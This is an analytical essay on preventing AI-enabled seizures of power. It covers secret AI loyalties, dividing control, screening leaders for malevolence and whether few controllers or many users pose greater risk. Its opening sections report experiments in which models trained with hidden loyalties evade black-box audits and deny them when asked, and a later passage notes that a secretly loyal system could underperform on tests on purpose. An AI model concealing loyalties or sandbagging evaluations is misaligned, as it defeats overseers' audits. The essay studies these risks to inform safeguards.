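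### Finding a secret loyalty

Buying from several suppliers is a precaution in case the army's inspectors miss a secret loyalty. Finding the loyalty before anyone deploys the system would be better, but recent experiments suggest this is difficult.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained AI models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances and behave normally the rest of the time. They then tested whether auditors could discover this by questioning the models. Auditors who didn't know whom a model served could hardly tell it from an ordinary one. Those who knew the politician's name did better, but still missed the loyalty most of the time. Checking the training data with an AI monitor worked better, and the monitor picked out suspicious examples even when they made up a small share of the total.

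These were small, openly available models, and there were few tests. Lamerton and Roger didn't try methods that look inside a model, which they think may work better. They cite an earlier experiment in which such methods recovered hidden objectives that direct questioning had missed. They also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test for auditors. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and don't admit to it when asked. An AI investigator's success depended greatly on how the behaviour had been trained into the model, and behaviours were harder to find in models better trained to conceal them.

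Neither experiment shows who would win a contest between a leading company and well-equipped inspectors. But both support Forethought's demand that auditors see the training data, the code and the inside of the model. An auditor who can only query the finished model gives weak protection, and in many companies the chief executive could decide how much the auditor sees.

### A leader who removes the checks

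Any of these remedies can fail if the leader abolishes it before seizing power. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could do this to many of them, but it gives several reasons to adopt them anyway.

One reason to divide control is that some checks can't then be removed without another party's consent. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service alone, and people who would lose influence if a board or an oversight committee disappeared have a motive to defend it. This is Madison's argument again, but a contract that requires both sides to agree gives much less protection if one side can ruin the other for refusing. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that companies might be in quite a weak position if the government demanded AI without safeguards.

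Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists. A company chief who would never spend years dismantling safeguards might still take power if it were easy. Most such people might never start a plot that required the help of several colleagues. Forethought thinks this could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could still get around the safeguards. That seems plausible, but there is no good way to count the people who would otherwise have tried. The argument also offers little reassurance about determined leaders, who may be the most dangerous.

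Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have some reason to agree now that nobody should be able to. This reason weakens once one company or government pulls clearly ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent AI could override any existing political or military authority. If that is right, checks have to be working before such a system exists, because it may be impossible to add them afterwards.

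### Emergencies, allies and blurred responsibility

Dividing control also slows decisions. If an enemy launches thousands of drones, an army that needs five signatures to respond may lose the war. Forethought admits that overly cautious rules could be burdensome, which would make them easier for a power-seeker to remove.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which studies the balance of power among people, states, companies and AI, suggests safeguards that operate after the government has started to act. The authority for an emergency AI system would expire automatically, an independent board could revoke it sooner, and the government would have to report publicly on how it used AI. These safeguards suit a pandemic that lasts for months but are less useful against a coup, which might be over before the board meets. Limits on scale may work better against a coup. For example, one officer could have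 permission to launch 50 defensive drones immediately but need more signatures to launch 5,000. The army would then respond more slowly to a large attack than to a small one.

**Fear of one coup can help someone else stage another.** A president might accuse a company chief of planting secret loyalties in the company's AI, send in friendly auditors and end up in control of it. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar argues for loyalty audits but cautions that they could shift the danger from one actor to another without reducing the total. Forethought's proposal to give information to legislators from all the major parties, as well as to employees and independent experts, is a partial answer. It only helps in a country that still has an opposition, because an inspector chosen by the opposition has a motive to report what the president's friend would overlook.

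Dividing a system among many organisations doesn't necessarily divide power over it. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the development and use of six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that centralised systems under the executive often escaped formal oversight, particularly in military and security institutions, which supports the case for dividing control. But fragmented systems could also contribute to authoritarianism, because they spread accountability among many parties. If one company supplies the cameras, another the software and a third the data, each can blame the others for an abuse, and none may have the power to stop it. Dividing the work among contractors limits abuse only if at least some of them can refuse to continue.

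### One AI project or several

The proposal to merge the West's leading AI projects into one is the hardest test of the case for dividing control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, examines how a merger would affect racing, security and power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

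Companies racing to build AGI have reason to neglect safety, and merging them into a single project might remove much of that pressure. It would also pool their computing power, which could give the United States a bigger lead over China and let it slow development when the technology became most dangerous. *ai centralization and the one ring*, an essay that deliberately presents only the case against a single project, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

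Having a single project might also make theft less likely. Suppose there are three projects, and thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the AI from each. If the chances are independent, there is about a 27% chance that they succeed at least once. A single project might attract more determined thieves, but even if they had a 20% chance of stealing its AI, theft would be less likely than with three projects.

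Hadshar and Davidson accept that these benefits are possible but doubt they would be large. China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal American AI. Governments could use regulation to reduce racing between companies without merging them, and could require strong security at all of them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals have a reason to expose each other's mistakes and to look more responsible.

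Forethought's main worry about a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Nobody outside the project would have the expertise to check its AI for secret loyalties, and if the project used its own AI for the audit, that AI might be disloyal too. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty could affect both. Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad on balance because of this concentration of power.

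A single project could be less dangerous if it trained the AI and then let many companies adapt it and sell access to it, while courts, legislators and allied countries supervised the project. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that these arrangements would depend on policy, whereas separate companies have to compete to survive. They had not seen a plan that adequately explained what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

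Davidson was somewhat more favourable to a centralised project in his later interview with AXRP. He said one designed carefully to prevent coups could be safer than the arrangements that existed in 2025, because little constrained the companies or what the government could demand of them. He still thought several well-regulated projects would be safer than one. Hadshar prefers a model based on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. An international body would govern the work but give contracts to several competing AI developers.

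Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what to do if the first project to develop AGI becomes so powerful that it amounts to a world government. In that case, the paper recommends a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, with fixed voting shares and an explicit time limit. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The time limit would be hard to enforce, because the people in charge of the world's most powerful AI might refuse to hand over control, and the coalition's other members would need some way to make them.

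## The view that the right people must be in charge

On the fourth view, a society should try harder to avoid having leaders who may turn out badly, not just rely on divided control to cope with them. Madison assumed that nobody can count on virtuous rulers, but supporters of this view think choosing rulers more carefully could make a large difference. Some would test people for dangerous traits before giving them power. Others already trust a particular actor, usually a democratic country or a careful AI company, and want it to get the most powerful technology first.

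### Malevolent people in power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue for screening. They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of four traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others to gain power or wealth and are indifferent to morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering. The traits tend to occur together, and milder forms of them are common.

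Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin repeatedly turned against former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film. Althaus and Baumann contrast these dictators with rulers such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev, who also came to power in autocratic systems but governed much less cruelly.

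Malevolent people may be more likely than others to gain power because they want it more and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Ruthlessness is especially useful in a revolution or a collapsing state, where a politician who won't betray or murder anyone is at a disadvantage. Narcissists also tend to make a good first impression.

The most dangerous people may be hard to recognise. Most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, so they may miss patient, charming psychopaths who are never arrested. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill later said Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that Western leaders may have made such remarks for diplomatic reasons.

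### How common the traits are

According to *What is malevolence?*, a later review, psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of the population. The figures depend heavily on the definition. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults when they combined all the available measures, but at 1.2% on a checklist that critics say puts too much weight on criminal behaviour. In an American sample of about 43,000 people, the rate of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2% under one counting rule and 1.0% under a stricter one.

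Some evidence suggests that malevolent traits are more common among people with power. Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people in certain professional groups, including managers and executives. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of general malevolence. But both the candidates and the students rated themselves, and the two groups differ in age and many other ways.

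These figures don't measure how many people would cause a catastrophe. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, but far fewer would start a war. *Reimagining malevolence* cautions against looking only at extreme scores, because moderate levels of several traits may matter too.

### Tests that candidates can't cheat

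A questionnaire is almost useless for screening a clever candidate, who can lie. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to manipulate. Former colleagues could rate the candidate, though a manipulative person may have charmed or frightened them. Investigators could look into the candidate's past. Brain scans might one day reveal pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of someone in pain.

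No such test is ready for use. Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, thinks imperfect tests would still be worth having. Employers could treat a bad score as one piece of evidence or as grounds for automatic rejection. They could also test people again before a promotion. Careful screening for important jobs has a precedent, since governments already investigate people who apply for security clearances.

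William McAuliffe, who studied this problem for his doctorate, was much less hopeful in a reply to Harris. He had found that tests which are harder to cheat are also much noisier, so those that are easier to cheat often predict an individual's behaviour better despite the lying. He thought a reliable alternative might need something as invasive as collecting, without permission, everything a person had written online.

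Another researcher, Clare Diane Harris, suggested combining several physical measurements. For example, a loud noise makes people blink, and most people blink harder if they are looking at an unpleasant picture. Researchers have studied whether this reaction is weaker in people with psychopathic traits. They have also measured brain waves and pupil size. Harris admitted that many of the effects are small, so no single measurement would be enough. Some police forces instead secretly stage situations that give officers a chance to be dishonest. This is harder to cheat because the officers don't know when they are being tested, but it is expensive.

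### What a fairly good test could achieve

In this illustrative example, 10,000 people apply for powerful jobs and 2% of them, or 200, would cause serious harm. A test catches 80% of the harmful candidates and clears 90% of the others, though no existing test is known to be this accurate. The second column shows what happens if candidates learn to game the test and it catches only 40% of the harmful ones.

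| | Test works as designed | Candidates game the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidates who pass | 40 | 120 |
| Harmless candidates who pass | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| Share of those who pass who are harmful | 0.45% | 1.3% |
| Harmful candidates flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Harmless candidates flagged | 980 | 980 |
| Share of those flagged who are harmful | 14% | 7.5% |

The working test removes more than three-quarters of the danger among the people who get the jobs. But about six in every seven people it flags are harmless, because harmless candidates far outnumber dangerous ones. Barring everyone who failed would stop 160 dangerous people and unfairly exclude 980 harmless ones.

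A second test reduces the unfairness but lets more harmful people through. Suppose everyone who fails the first test takes another that is equally accurate, and only those who fail both are rejected. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, 98 harmless people are rejected instead of 980, but 72 harmful people get through, or 0.74% of those who pass. Clare Diane Harris also wants tests whose errors are unrelated, but this may be hard to achieve because someone charming enough to fool their colleagues may also fool an interviewer.

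The remaining risk also grows with each new leader. If each leader has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful leader among 20 is about 33%. The working test lowers this to about 9%, and the gamed test to about 24%. So even with a good test, a society still needs some protection against its leaders.

### Fanatics and other people the test would miss

A test for malevolence might miss a sincere fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they have the whole truth, see the world as a struggle between good and evil, and accept any violence that helps their side. Some aren't especially selfish or sadistic, and many are willing to die for their cause.

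By the essay's count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst intentional mass killings since 1800, and fanatics were responsible for about 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. The count depends on some debatable decisions, such as treating the Second World War as three events. It is also hard to tell whether an ideology caused a war or merely justified it. One commenter argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism happened mainly because one side was much stronger than the other.

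Fanatics may be easier to recognise than psychopaths because they often announce their beliefs. Hitler set out his racial theories and his support for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before he took power. But many Germans agreed with him or thought they could control him.

Screening also does nothing about people who never apply for a job. Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, distinguishes malevolent preferences that could lead to an existential catastrophe by themselves from milder ones that couldn't. The simplest route to catastrophe is an AGI that faithfully serves someone with preferences of the first kind. But milder preferences might be enough if something made them worse. For example, developers might ask an AI to work out what its owner would want after long reflection, and the answer might be more extreme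 than anything the owner wanted before. A flaw in training could also distort the owner's wishes. Finally, a malevolent person might attack a well-behaved AI or build a hostile one to oppose it.

The person responsible could be a researcher, a politician, a spy or a hacker. Screening might keep the first two out of important positions, but stopping a hacker takes good computer security. Such security also works against people whose malevolence nobody has detected. Buhler counts this as a reason to doubt that malevolence needs separate attention.

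### Getting there before the wrong people

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, feared that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI for repression and conquest. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by developing AI quickly, securing its supply chains and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped that even its rivals would eventually be better off joining than competing.

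Amodei said more about the dangers within democracies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party was still first on his list of those who might use AI to seize power, but the list also included democratic governments and AI companies. Like Forethought, he warned that people could use AI to get around democratic safeguards because so few are needed to operate it. AI companies have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. He wanted democracies to use AI to defend themselves but to rule out mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

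A few people who don't answer to voters could also end up controlling a democracy's technological lead. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that if an American company built superintelligence first, its chief executive or board would control it by default, and the United States would no longer be a liberal democracy. The commenter thought the government might intervene in time. That would prevent rule by the company, but the outcome would then depend on who ran the government.

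President Trump took this view in September 2026, when he rejected guardrails for AI and said that the only one it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. His supporters could reasonably say that voters choose the president, and that a strong one can stand up to AI companies that nobody else can control. But if the president is the only guardrail, the protection lasts only until a worse one takes office. Strength and intelligence also make a leader more effective, whether the leader's aims are good or bad. Althaus and Baumann consider malevolent people more dangerous when they are intelligent, partly because they are better at hiding their malevolence.

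### Why good intentions can lead to a race

simeon_c (2023), in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, explains how fear of misuse can give a developer a reason to go faster. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that whoever builds AGI first will have enormous power over everyone else. Suppose he also believes that he is more ethical than his rivals. He should then try to win, because he thinks the world will be safer in his hands. He may also want to build a defensive AI before weaker systems help terrorists to make biological weapons. None of this requires him to have bad intentions.

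But racing makes accidents more likely, because hurried engineers may choose the easiest repair that seems to work. A developer can reduce misuse by restricting access, but that doesn't help if the AI itself behaves in ways nobody intended. simeon_c adds that people who worry about misuse and people who worry about accidents mostly want the same measures, such as audits and licences, and disagree mainly about speed.

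In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how a developer might weigh the two dangers. Going faster might add 0.03 percentage points to the risk of an AI catastrophe for every percentage point it added to the developer's share of the future. A developer who thought a rival's victory was even a tenth as bad as a catastrophe would find this worthwhile, because each point of share would be worth as much to it as avoiding 0.1 points of catastrophe risk, more than the 0.03 points added. But if two developers reason this way and speed up equally, neither gains any share, and together they add 0.06 points of risk. Christiano himself thought governments should not let companies take a 10% risk of an AI takeover, whatever the companies stood to gain.

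Supporters of a lead can reply that a developer who is far ahead can slow down and work on safety. This is true if the lead is large and the developer is willing to give some of it up. The argument is much less reassuring if a distrusted rival is a few months behind, because the developer then has the strongest reason not to wait.

### Whether power changes people

Choosing good people may not be enough if power makes them worse. Bendahan and colleagues (2015), whom Althaus and Baumann cite, tested this with games played for real money. Volunteers acting as leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves at a cost to the group. Leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose took this option more often. In a second experiment, people who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them behave worse over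 time.

The experiment is good evidence that power can affect behaviour, but its conditions were very different from those of governing a country. The sums were small and the leaders held power only briefly. They also faced no courts or voters, which might have restrained them, and no threats to their lives, which might have made them more ruthless. Another study that Althaus and Baumann cite, by Cislak and colleagues (2018), linked power over others to aggression and exploitation, but linked control over one's own life to less aggression. Some forms of power may therefore not corrupt. Aggressive people may also be more likely to seek power over others in the first place.

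Even a small corrupting effect of power would matter. Suppose the working test lets through leaders of whom 0.45% are harmful, and power later corrupts 1% of the rest. The share of harmful leaders rises to about 1.4%, roughly what it would be if candidates had gamed the test. Testing leaders again in office could help, but a leader who has changed for the worse has a strong reason to refuse. Another commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concluded that power should be spread out because nobody can guarantee that a benevolent ruler will stay benevolent.

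### Diagnosing dead dictators

The historical case for screening relies on judging the personalities of people no psychologist ever tested. Some of the evidence comes from unreliable witnesses such as Speer, who served 20 years in prison for his part in Hitler's regime and had good reason to portray Hitler as the malevolent one. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good.

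But the case doesn't depend entirely on these diagnoses. Jones and Olken (2005) studied economic growth after national leaders died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy, yet growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies. This is fairly good evidence that it matters who is in charge, but it doesn't show that malevolence is the trait that matters, or that a test could detect it in advance.

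### Who does the choosing

Whoever runs the tests also gains power. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. The Soviet Union did something similar when its psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals. Examiners appointed by several rival parties would be harder to control. Publishing the results instead of using them to bar anyone would leave the decision to voters. But in the example above, voters would be wrong about six times out of seven if they assumed that a candidate who failed was harmful.

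80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests that countries could make non-malevolence a condition of holding political office. Such a rule would be hardest to apply to the most powerful people. American presidents don't need a security clearance, and a founder who holds most of a company's voting shares can ignore a bad screening result. In a dictatorship, the dictator would appoint the examiners. Althaus and Baumann reply that screening would help even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it.

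People are also poor judges of their own trustworthiness. *What is malevolence?* notes that narcissists often sincerely believe they are saving the world and that anyone who disagrees is stupid or immoral. People without such traits can also be dangerous when they are confident that their cause is good. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recalled the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged in the name of freedom.

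The idea that trustworthy developers should develop powerful technology first has a serious problem. If five companies race because each believes it is the most ethical, at least four are wrong, and all five have made an accident more likely. An outsider can't settle the matter by asking them. A company's willingness to let inspectors in and accept limits it can't later remove is better evidence, although a patient power-seeker might agree to both until it was far enough ahead to ignore them.

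## Whether a few controllers or many users are the greater danger

If nobody can reliably tell who deserves power, it matters how many people a society has to trust. Keeping a dangerous AI system from the public protects against outsiders, such as a cult that wants to start a plague, but it also gives whoever still has the system more power over everyone else. Releasing the system reduces that power and weakens the protection against outsiders. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, notes that the remedies can seem contradictory, since surveillance needed to stop terrorists may gradually spread to other uses.

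Much of the dispute between the four views depends on which danger is greater. People who mainly fear outsiders tend to want few controllers, chosen carefully. People who mainly fear controllers would rather spread the technology and rely on its other users, or on defences such as filters and backups, to limit the damage.

### How the risk changes with the number of holders

Call anyone who has a dangerous technology and can use it without permission a holder. If there are N holders and each has an independent chance p of harmful aims, the chance that at least one has them is

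1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, this is 0.1% for one holder and about 63% for a thousand. That looks like a strong case for having only one, but it ignores what the other holders might do. If they stop an attacker with chance s, the risk of a catastrophe is roughly

N × p × (1 − s)

as long as the result is small. A single holder has nobody to stop it, so the risk is simply p. Sharing is therefore safer than having one unopposed holder when N × (1 − s) is below 1.

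If the other holders stop 95% of attackers, ten holders pose half the risk of one, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Twenty holders pose the same risk as one, and a thousand pose about fifty times as much.

| Holders | Chance that at least one has harmful aims | Risk if the others stop 95% of attackers | Share of attackers the others must stop to match a single holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% (there are no others) | – |
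| 10 | 1% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.9% | 99.9% |

The table keeps s the same regardless of the number of holders, which may be wrong. If each of the other holders has an independent 50% chance of stopping an attacker, ten holders together pose only about 2% of the risk that one does, and a thousand pose almost none. That assumption could be roughly right for a coup, because the plotters have to defeat every extra rival, but it is wrong for an engineered virus, because once the virus is spreading, the thousandth laboratory can add little to what the first few have already done.

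Stopping an attacker also takes resources. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, suggests that defenders could win many contests if they had far more computing power than attackers. But the same advantage would help a controller who owns most of the computers. Forethought estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030. Someone who can run only one copy at home would have far less power than the company, even with the same model.

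### Where the formula fails

Holders often aren't independent. Ten generals in the same junta, for example, may all want the same thing. If ten holders always share the same aims, the chance that any of them is harmful stays at 0.1%, but if one is, the other nine will help instead of resisting. The risk is then the same as with one holder, so giving the technology to nine friends of the president adds no protection.

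The value of p also varies from person to person. Powerful positions may attract ruthless people and make some of them worse, so the single holder could easily be more dangerous than an average user. Suppose the controller has a 2% chance of harmful aims and each user has a 0.1% chance. If users stop 95% of the attackers among them, a hundred users pose about a quarter of the controller's risk, but a thousand pose more than twice the controller's risk. The average user's p may also rise as the technology spreads. The first users might be hospitals and universities that the developer has vetted, but once anyone can download the system, people who want to do harm will seek it out.

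The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A lone user with a virus might kill millions of people. A controller with a monopoly might kill as many, or kill few and rule the rest for generations. Someone who considers lasting tyranny much worse than a single disaster should give more weight to the risk from a controller, perhaps enough to favour sharing the technology with a thousand people.

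### Coup risk and proliferation risk

Forethought makes a similar comparison without the formula. It asks how coup risk and proliferation risk, the danger that terrorists or foreign adversaries obtain a capability, each depend on who has access. Forethought strongly advises against giving one actor exclusive access to a dangerous capability, because coup risk is then very high. Giving nobody access would be safer, but only if nobody can get around the safeguards, since a person who did would have the capability alone. Forethought therefore prefers that several trusted bodies share access to dangerous capabilities.

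The comparison gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether a few controllers or many users are the greater danger. It does show that there are options other than secrecy and release to everyone. Sharing with a few trusted bodies is one, and it resembles the second row of the table if those bodies have different loyalties and can use what they receive.

Restricting access to a technology can also leave it in fewer hands than anyone intended. Company leaders may conceal how capable their internal systems are, and in April 2025 Forethought pointed out that nothing required them to disclose this. Courts and legislators are unlikely to ask for access to a system they don't know exists. If the system is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it could even deliberately do badly on tests.

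In 2026, Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release and set out to strengthen the defences of critical organisations first, under an initiative called Glasswing. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a useful precedent but argues that Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a group would need fewer people to disrupt chosen targets. Glasswing gives defenders a head start against hackers, but it helps less against a controller who means harm, because the developer chooses which defenders get that head start.

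### Mistakes by well-meaning holders

When more people control a technology, there are also more chances for one of them to make an honest mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of altruistic people, any one of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for everyone.

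Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a virus more infectious, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though all ten mean well. If publication needed the agreement of at least six, the chance would be about 0.015%. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse and argue that people in this position should give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks.

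If one user's mistake could cause a disaster, p should therefore include error as well as malice. This strengthens the case for restriction, but it doesn't show that one holder is best. A single laboratory would still have a 10% chance of publishing by mistake, far more than a group that decides by majority. Requiring all ten laboratories to agree could instead block publication that would save lives. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will do so about 65% of the time.

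*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history doesn't support the advice to conform, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection matters more when the group's leader is the danger. Under a rule of deferring to the majority, Vasili Arkhipov would have had to let the Soviet submarine launch its nuclear torpedo in 1962. Employees who refuse an illegal order or warn the press also act without the group's consent.

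*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse doesn't apply to every kind of decision-maker. A laboratory that knows nine others had the same information and didn't publish it can treat that as evidence that publishing is a bad idea. This would reduce honest mistakes among careful people, but it wouldn't stop someone who controls the technology and wants a disaster.

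### Deaths caused by governments and by other groups

In the past, controllers have killed far more people than outsiders have. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987, or 1.9 million a year. The Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks by non-state groups, records roughly 400,000 deaths, including those of attackers, between 1970 and 2017, or under 9,000 a year.

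Rummel's totals are controversial. He combined published estimates of very uneven quality and chose a figure within their range. Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked the numbers for Tito's Yugoslavia and thought they were much too high. Rummel's total for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is several times the figure that many historians accept after seeing Soviet archives. Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in the Chinese famine of 1958–62. Whether the famine belongs in the count depends on how much Mao and his officials knew and intended.

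Even if the true total were only a tenth of Rummel's first figure, governments would still have killed about 20 times as many people a year as terrorists did. This ratio is rough because the periods differ and the terrorism database leaves out much of the killing by rebel armies.

But the comparison reflects the two groups' means more than their aims. Governments had armies, prisons and railways, while terrorists mostly had guns and bombs. If AI gives small groups the means to kill millions, the old ratio could be a poor guide. The comparison also leaves out the many killings by outsiders that governments prevented, which nobody can count.

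Other holders may also stop a killer too late. Vietnam's army overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in January 1979, after the regime had caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths in less than four years. In the formula, stopping an attacker means preventing the catastrophe, so Vietnam's intervention counts as a failure.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo killed so few people

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the best test case for what determined outsiders could do before AI. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Some members were trained scientists, and the cult was rich enough to build its own chemical plant. The police largely left it alone for years.

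Its biological attacks failed. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from vehicles in and around Tokyo, with no known victims. In 1993 they sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have caught anthrax. The bacteria were a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in June 1994. It also built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked and never worked properly. By March 1995 the leaders expected a police raid, so their chemists hurriedly made an impure batch for the subway. Members released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas, which spread the gas badly. Purer sarin and a better way of spreading it might have killed many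 more than 13 people.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of how terrorists develop biological and chemical weapons, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. They concluded that making these weapons takes practical skill that is hard to learn from documents, and that biological weapons are harder to make than chemical ones. But they also compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless chambers are little evidence that the next will be harmless.

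So the main protection was the difficulty of the work. The police didn't raid the cult's compound until two days after the subway attack, which suggests that s, the chance of someone else stopping the attacker, was low. The small number of successful attacks therefore doesn't prove that society can handle outsiders. An AI tutor could have told Aum's biologists that they had the wrong strain, but it couldn't have supplied the right one. Even so, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* says that missing information may hold attackers back more with biological weapons than with any other kind.

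### What experts expected in 2025

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to estimate the chance of several kinds of catastrophe by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy.

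| | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with pragmatic safeguards | Experts who put it in their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 26.8% |

The experts considered the two dangers about equally likely. The three-point gap in the first column means little because the 95% ranges largely overlap, at 12% to 25% for power centralisation and 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks. Added safeguards lowered both estimates by around two-fifths.

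The two categories don't correspond neatly to controllers and outsiders. "Power centralisation" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without a coup or harmful aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covered governments that build autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers. Either could also count as a catastrophe if the financial losses were large enough, even if no one died.

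There are other reasons to treat the percentages cautiously. Each expert estimated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The survey described the safeguards only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so the experts may have imagined very different policies, and we cannot tell how many were thinking of ones that would restrain a company chief or a president.

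The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. Giving developers and governments this responsibility makes sense if they mean well, but otherwise users and the public have to rely for protection on the people endangering them.

Martin gave various scenarios rough scores, which he describes as intuition, and reached a different ranking. He rated war the biggest threat, and he thought global totalitarianism could be very severe but wasn't very plausible. He saw no obvious way for a gradual decline of society to lead to an existential catastrophe, with the spread of dangerous weapons as the main exception. War is also hard to place in this comparison, because controllers start most large wars, often without meaning to cause the catastrophe that follows.

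### The case for restricting access

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare advanced AI with the materials for weapons of mass destruction, which governments already try to keep from terrorists. They want governments to know where the most powerful AI chips are, developers to protect model weights from theft, and AI systems to have safeguards against people who want help with a weapon.

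Their argument is strongest for biological weapons, because one release can infect people everywhere and giving more people the same AI does little to stop it. In the formula, s is low and N should be small. They also expect rival governments to cooperate, since terrorists threaten all of them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons for much the same reason.

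Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want a single holder. They expect each great power to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, and they think this threat can deter attempts at dominance. The result would be a few holders who restrain one another, as in the upper rows of the table.

However, this arrangement mostly protects governments from other governments. China has a strong reason to sabotage an American project that could dominate the world, but much less reason to stop an American president from using AI to cancel an election. People in the few countries that hold the technology would still need protection from their own governments.

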